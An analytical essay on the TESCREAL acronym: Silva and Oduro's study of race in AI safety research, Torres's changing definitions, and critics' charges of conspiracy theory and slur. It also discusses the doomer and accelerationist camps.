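The most ambitious use of the paper so far is Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), which examines how research on AI safety treats racism against Black people. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought takes one kind of human being, the white bourgeois man, to represent all of humanity. They apply this to AI safety, saying that how the field is defined determines whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias.

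In their introduction, Silva and Oduro write that Gebru and Torres "trace much of the AI safety movement's intellectual lineage to first-wave eugenics". Silva and Oduro then draw their own conclusion, that the exclusion of anti-Blackness from the field "is not an accident" but a feature of the field's roots and goals. Later they spell out all seven names, credit Gebru and Torres, and write about "members of the TESCREAL bundle" without further attribution, though an index would record all of this as a single citation.

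Silva and Oduro also state the theory more strongly than its inventors did. They say the group bases its beliefs on consequentialism and "total utilitarianism", the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being. Torres had already denied that members need to be utilitarians. One of their two examples of this reasoning is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who told Rolling Stone that machines smarter than people are a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. But people can rank extinction above discrimination without adding up well-being, and Hinton came to the subject through his own research.

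Unlike most users of the term, Silva and Oduro also collected data. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics papers. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

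Part of this gap follows from the definitions. The models had to put each paper into exactly one class. Ethics included discrimination, while safety covered misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would therefore normally count as ethics, whatever its authors thought about safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the definitions are their main design decision, and they chose this definition of safety because it reflects how institutions now use the word. Their figures are good evidence that safety researchers rarely write about race.

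The figures are not evidence that eugenics is the reason. Silva and Oduro stated three expectations and said what results would refute each one, which is more than other users of TESCREAL have done. But they drew all three from Wynter, and none would be refuted if Gebru and Torres were wrong about the history. The same numbers could arise because some researchers specialise in discrimination and others in loss of control. Silva and Oduro also found that Nvidia and Cohere cover discriminatory outcomes in their safety frameworks while most developers set no threshold for them, and a shared ancestry does not explain that difference within one industry.

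Oduro works at the research institute Data & Society, where Torres is an affiliate. This loose tie makes the citation weaker evidence that the word is spreading beyond the circle of the people who coined it, though it is no reason to doubt the findings.

### Fields that use the word and fields that do not

These works come from psychedelic studies, AI ethics, biosemiotics, the critical study of transhumanism, human rights and Black studies. Most of them criticise an industry or an institution and use the acronym to connect a local complaint to a larger pattern. They were chosen because they use the word, so they cannot show how common it is in any field, and nobody seems to have measured that. Silva and Oduro's collection would be a good place to start, but they coded its papers for topic, methods, evidence and the treatment of race, not for use of the word.

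The word is probably rare in technical AI safety. Silva and Oduro found that 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, and a researcher reporting a model's test score seldom needs to discuss where the field's ideas came from. Those who do discuss the field's history have a motive to choose other words, because the acronym classifies many of their colleagues and funders.

Analytic philosophers have a different reason for not using the term. They usually examine a doctrine such as longtermism one premise at a time. For instance, they ask whether people who do not yet exist can have claims on us, and the answer does not depend on longtermists' past associations. Torres is familiar with this kind of work, having published in journals such as Synthese, Inquiry and Metaphilosophy. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of AI, has commented on the word, chiefly to call it polemical.

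### Torres's entry for Oxford

Oxford University Press has published a reference entry by Torres titled "TESCREAL", written after the First Monday paper. Torres had earlier seen a sprawl without clear borders, but the entry's summary describes a single "TESCREAL movement" that dates from the early 1990s. The movement has "at its core" the philosophy that advanced technology will create posthumans who spread through the universe. This account is easier to test than the earlier one, because one can ask whether a given person believes that philosophy. It also excludes donors who pay for mosquito nets and have no opinion about posthumans.

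The account of the movement's history has also changed. Torres had earlier emphasized modern cosmism, but the summary lists nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism and eugenics among the movement's roots. This is closer to Dave Troy's account of the C in TESCREAL, though it leaves out his conclusions about the Kremlin.

Torres also writes that, on the TESCREAL view, humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure its builders can control it. Many people at the leading companies would recognise this as their position. But it does not describe doomers such as Yudkowsky, who has campaigned for an international halt and whom Torres has always counted as part of the bundle. The paper had accounted for both camps by treating utopia and apocalypse as two sides of one belief.

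The entry shows that an academic publisher considered the subject worth including in a work of reference. It is weaker evidence that scholars have accepted the term, because Torres, who wrote the entry, helped coin the term and recommends it there as "a powerful new way of understanding and critiquing the AGI race". Torres adds that a growing number of scholars are examining the techno-utopian ideologies behind AGI. That may well be true, but scholars can examine these ideologies without calling them TESCREAL.

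## Whether the word describes people or abuses them, and who has adopted it

Torres's Oxford entry puts one philosophy at the core of the movement, and Torres now uses much the same philosophy to decide who belongs. Earlier definitions depended on how many of the seven movements a person had joined or was connected to.

### Who counts as a TESCREAList

In the Truthdig essay of June 2023, Torres defines "TESCREAList" in two ways. The first definition, near the beginning, is "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle". The second, much later, is "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", and Torres gives as examples Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The First Monday paper uses the word more loosely, for people who subscribe to, or appear to endorse, any or all of the seven ideologies.

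Torres later narrowed the definition in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, an essay that had appeared by September 2026. Under this definition, a TESCREAList must hold a "posthuman eschatology", the belief that we ought to create one or more posthuman species. Torres adds that Gebru may interpret the word differently.

The tests give different results for an effective altruist who donates only to malaria charities, for Yudkowsky, and for Yoshua Bengio, judged on the evidence Gebru gave in May 2023.

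| Test | Malaria donor | Yudkowsky | Bengio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses most or all of the seven | No | Yes | No evidence |
| Has links to more than one | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
| Endorses, or appears to endorse, any or all | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Holds a posthuman eschatology | No | Yes | No evidence |

The malaria donor belongs to one of the seven movements, which is enough under the First Monday wording. Whether the donor has links to a second depends on what counts as a link, since anyone who goes to an effective altruism conference will probably meet longtermists there. But in an FAQ published a couple of months after the paper, Torres wrote that the term would not cover effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare.

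Yudkowsky, one of Torres's standard examples, passes every test, though he passes the first only narrowly, with four of the seven ideologies. He calls himself a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement, became one of the most influential singularitarians and founded the Rationalist community.

Bengio is the hardest case. Gebru did not call him a TESCREAList, but she placed him with the bundle because of his essay on rogue AI and its citations of Bostrom. People of Color in Tech added that he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. These facts connect him with Bostrom and with a campaign, but they don't show whether he thinks humanity ought to create its successors. Somebody could fear rogue AI precisely because they want human beings to stay as they are.

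The newest of the four tests is the fairest because it depends on what a person believes. But Torres presents it as a necessary condition for the label, then writes as if it were sufficient. The test also casts doubt on earlier classifications. Bankman-Fried qualified in 2023 through effective altruism and longtermism, but the Truthdig essay gives no evidence of what he thought about posthumans.

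Nobody seems to have measured how many people fit the label. Torres says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that the belief is so common there that many don't use the name. When Torres posted the essay on LessWrong, one commenter guessed that 5 to 10 per cent of the area's adults, and fewer than 20 per cent of technology company employees, were transhumanists in Torres's sense. Torres cites no survey, but one could settle the matter.

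### Incompatible views under one name

The most common objection is that the word treats people who disagree as if they held one set of beliefs. In a June 2024 article in Asterisk, a magazine connected with effective altruism, Brennan begins by granting that the concept is useful. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about almost everything about AI, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from ours should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them with Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws. An outsider needs a name for what the two parties share, such as "liberal democracy".

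Brennan complains that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may accept the case for worrying about advanced AI but reject transhumanism. Brennan also notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a simpler version of the objection on a podcast in December 2024. "I've never in my life met a cosmist," he said, adding that he was apparently great friends with them. The New Zealand writer Danyl McLauchlan had made a similar point on the radio in July 2024, saying that effective altruists who help the poor were astounded to learn they were supposedly part of a eugenics conspiracy.

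Torres replies that neither author ever claimed that all TESCREALists are the same, and attributes the objection to "the narcissism of small differences", the tendency of similar people to exaggerate what divides them. Torres asks the reader to imagine a map of ideologies six feet wide. The seven ideologies occupy separate places when seen up close but merge when seen from across the room, while Torres and Gebru are more than five feet away from them on the map.

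How alike the seven TESCREAL ideologies are depends on what is compared. Their hopes for the distant future are probably similar, but their followers can use their money in very different ways, such as donating to fight malaria or investing in brain uploading.

Torres has a better answer to Habryka, because the essay describes modern cosmism as nearly identical to longtermism. Habryka could therefore know many people who hold cosmist views without using the name. Yudkowsky's institute also employed the cosmist Ben Goertzel. But if the doctrines are that similar, including cosmism adds Goertzel to the history and hardly any new beliefs. Brennan jokes in a footnote that without the C, the letters could be rearranged to spell REALEST.

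### The charge of conspiracy theory

Sennesh and Hughes argued in June 2023 that TESCREAL was a left-wing conspiracy theory that grouped philosophies with incompatible tenets. Torres calls this "risible", arguing that the acronym is a descriptive claim about which ideologies produced Silicon Valley's worldview. Torres also says that they wrote before Torres or Gebru had published anything about TESCREALism or explained it in a talk or podcast interview, and so relied on a handful of social media posts.

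The dates support only part of this. The full explanation in Truthdig came out three days after Sennesh and Hughes's article, and the First Monday paper ten months after it. But Torres had given the four reasons for the bundle on Twitter in March, and had published a Salon article about the industry's fear of human extinction on 11 June, the day before Sennesh and Hughes's article. Gebru had been lecturing on eugenics and AGI since February, so the argument was already public, though she may not have used the acronym in her first talks.

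Sennesh and Hughes did not withdraw the objection once they could read the paper. In July 2025 they appeared together on the left-wing podcast Bungacast. The notes for the episode, *Are we living in fast times* (2025), open with the question "What is wrong with the acronym TESCREAL?" and link to their original article. Hughes is an awkward case for the theory because he is a left-wing transhumanist, while Torres now describes the core of the bundle as a libertarian version of transhumanism. If Hughes wants to create posthumans, he meets Torres's requirement but does not fit that description.

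"Conspiracy theory" is the wrong name for most of what Gebru and Torres argue. A conspiracy requires secret coordination, whereas their evidence consists of mailing lists, shared offices, donations and published books. One reader on a forum for effective altruists, an audience unlikely to sympathise with Gebru and Torres, asked whether loosely categorising people in an unflattering way really amounts to a conspiracy theory. Torres has since written an article called "What If TESCREAL Is a Conspiracy?", and links to it as evidence of how many leading figures at AI companies have ties to the movement.

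The theory does resemble a conspiracy theory in how it handles denials. Torres warns readers not to let TESCREALists "fool" them about how far apart their communities are, and says people don't call themselves transhumanists because transhumanism is so widespread. If both professing a belief and not professing it count as evidence for the theory, people who are wrongly classified cannot show that they are.

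*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the ancestry of Gebru and Torres's critique, as they did for the movements they criticize. It argues that almost everything they say about the movements' religious character echoes theological and ideological debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If an idea's ancestry discredits it, their critique is open to the same objection. The argument does not weaken their evidence about what prominent members have said recently on race and intelligence, because that evidence does not depend on ancestry.

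### Polemic and slur

Seth Lazar told Religion News Service in May 2026 that TESCREAL "is highly polemical" and leaves out many strands in the history of AI that do not fit its story. Torres answered that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which addresses the word's tone but not Lazar's more serious complaint about history.

Torres does address the history in the essay on the acronym, challenging "TESCREAL deniers like Seth Lazar" to explain the race for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without mentioning all seven ideologies. One example Torres would use is Goertzel, who got the term "artificial general intelligence" from a former employee, Shane Legg. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, which got early money from Peter Thiel with the help of a conference that Thiel had founded with Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

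This is good evidence that the seven movements belong in the history. Lazar argues that other things belong in it too, and both claims can be true. Torres names some of them, including capitalism and the "Californian ideology", a phrase from a 1995 essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. Torres also suggests the subject to doctoral students.

Torres now also gives the ideology more weight than in 2023, when the Truthdig essay presented profit and the bundle as two parts of one explanation. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026), a guide for journalists published in November, says that the AI companies were founded "not for profit" but to realise a utopian vision, and that profit became significant only after ChatGPT's release in 2022. It also says that every major company in the AI race emerged directly from the TESCREAL movement. That is plausible for DeepMind and OpenAI, but much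 less so for Meta, which was selling advertising long before it trained large AI models.

Torres concedes that calling the word a slur "isn't entirely inaccurate", because the authors introduced the term for people they consider racist, sexist and dangerous. Torres therefore considers it reasonable for TESCREALists to dislike the name, "though it doesn't change the fact that they are" TESCREALists.

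A commenter on LessWrong replied that one can say the same about any slur, and that by Torres's own admission the charge is entirely accurate. The commenter also noted that the essay gives many sources for the beliefs about posthumans but none for the accusations of racism and sexism. Torres had supplied such evidence elsewhere, including Bostrom's email, but the complaint identifies a real problem. A word can both describe and condemn, as "fascist" does, but the test for being a TESCREAList concerns only posthumans. Calling someone a TESCREAList also accuses them of bigotry, which meeting the test does not establish.

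Another commenter asked why Torres did not simply say "posthumanist". Torres answered that academics already use that word for something quite different, and that some have called Torres a "critical posthumanist". Torres granted, however, that TESCREAL is strange and needs explaining. A reply in the thread proposed "transhumanism", which already exists and fits the people in question. That word would lose the history that Torres wants the acronym to carry, as well as the built-in condemnation.

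Torres attributes some of the hostility to politics, arguing that using the word amounts to citing Gebru and Torres, which people in Silicon Valley who find them too "woke" do not want to do. That may be true of some executives, but politics does not reliably predict who will use the word. Sammons adopted it in a conservative Catholic magazine and credited both authors, while Maréchal heard complaints about it from colleagues in civil society.

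### Doomers and accelerationists

In the debate about AI risk, use of the word depends on the argument that doomers and accelerationists belong together because they want the same future. Torres calls the worldviews of Yudkowsky and Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who promotes effective accelerationism online as Beff Jezos, "identical twins". By Torres's account, both men want superintelligence as soon as possible and hope that posthumans will spread through the universe and build a civilisation powered by the stars. The only significant difference Torres finds is that Yudkowsky wants to wait until researchers know how to give such a system human values, whereas Verdon does not mind what it values so long as it is conscious.

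Torres also says that both men are "pro-extinctionist", meaning that they would accept the end of the human species if the right successors replaced it. The evidence about Yudkowsky is a podcast remark that if sacrificing humanity were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that care about one another and have fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off". The remark supports placing him among people with a posthuman eschatology, but it is conditional. He also thinks that an AI built with present methods would kill everyone and fail to become that kind of successor, whereas Verdon wants to go ahead with building AI anyway.

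The obvious objection is that the two men disagree about what governments should do now. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to stop the development of dangerous AI, enforced if necessary by military strikes on data centres, while accelerationists want as little regulation as possible. Torres describes Yudkowsky's proposed pause as temporary, but Brennan's description of it as indefinite seems more accurate, since nobody knows when or whether researchers will solve the problem Yudkowsky wants solved first.

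Brennan's comparison shows that each side is partly right. Saying that Republicans and Democrats are both liberal democrats is true and informative, but it does not help anyone decide how to vote. Similarly, TESCREAL can describe what Yudkowsky and Verdon hope will happen in a million years, but it is of little help to a legislator deciding whether to license a data centre. On that question Torres, who has supported a moratorium on AI research, is closer to Yudkowsky than Verdon is.

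### Explaining a worry and refuting it

Torres mostly claims that the bundle explains why people fear AI, not that the fear is mistaken. The Truthdig essay says that the ideologies explain the emergence of "AI doomerism", but does not argue that AI is safe. The guide for journalists even reports the companies' warning that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, and adds that one aligned with the TESCREAL worldview would probably end the species too. Brennan quotes an older article in which Torres said that a global catastrophe was almost certainly a matter of time if technology kept advancing at its current rate. Torres therefore agrees with the doomers that the technology could be fatal, but disagrees with them about whether a good version of it exists.

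In her reply to Bengio, Gebru told researchers to deal with the racism in their own field before trying to save humanity. That could be sound advice even if rogue AI were a real threat. People of Color in Tech, reporting her posts, went further and described the elite's concerns as "fantasies".

Some later writers have made the second claim, or come close to it. Maréchal presents the idea that AI is the most transformative technology of all time as a conclusion that is rooted in the cult's beliefs and that the mainstream now treats as settled. But people can also reach that conclusion by watching what AI systems do. In *Red Lines*, an article for the Reactionary Politics Research Network, Wallens (2026) argues that warnings of a rogue AI apocalypse conceal the industry's reactionary aims. She includes warnings from both chief executives and former employees turned whistleblowers. An executive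 may benefit from making a product sound powerful, but an employee who resigns to criticise the company usually gives up money and influence, so the same motive is unlikely to explain both groups' warnings.

Whether an AI system would escape human control depends on how the system works, not on the origins of the belief that it would or the motives of the people who hold it. Brennan adds that a person who thinks AI might kill everyone within thirty years needs no special philosophy to be alarmed, because most of the people at risk are already alive. This also weakens the claim that the TESCREAL bundle explains the fear, at least for researchers like Bengio, whose reasons may be mainly technical.

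### People who call themselves TESCREALists

Only a few people are on record as adopting the label. Andreessen is the best-documented case. According to Truthdig, he described himself for a while on his Twitter profile as a "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList" and as an AI accelerationist. The essay uses the past tense, so he may have removed the word by 15 June 2023. Torres guesses that he realised it "isn't intended to be a compliment". It seems likelier that he knew this from the start, since almost everyone then using the word was attacking people like him, and that he dropped it when he tired of the joke. He does not seem to have explained either decision.

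There is much less evidence that a group has adopted the word. A commenter on Torres's LessWrong post cited an "LGBTESCREAL" cluster on Twitter, whose name joins the acronym to LGBT, as the clearest example of people reclaiming it. The commenter thought Andreessen had tried something similar and given up. We can tell from one comment that somebody noticed the joke, but not how many people shared it or whether they meant it. On a science-fiction forum, another person imagined an accuser and answered, "You're goddamn right I am", then dismissed Gebru and Torres's critique, but may have been defending transhumanism more than the acronym.

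Torres applies the word most earnestly to their own life, claiming to have been "an active member of the TESCREAL movement for 10 years", from 2009 to 2019. Torres is using the name retrospectively, since it did not exist until three years after they left.

Opponents of the movement have shown more interest in organising under the word. In October 2026, Torres (2026) announced in *Humor and Dread* that talks were under way with about fifteen academics and activists to found an "anti-TESCREAL institute". The group had a little money to start with and wanted to expand quickly. Torres hoped the institute might also publish a finished book on the movement, which Bloomsbury could not bring out until spring 2028.
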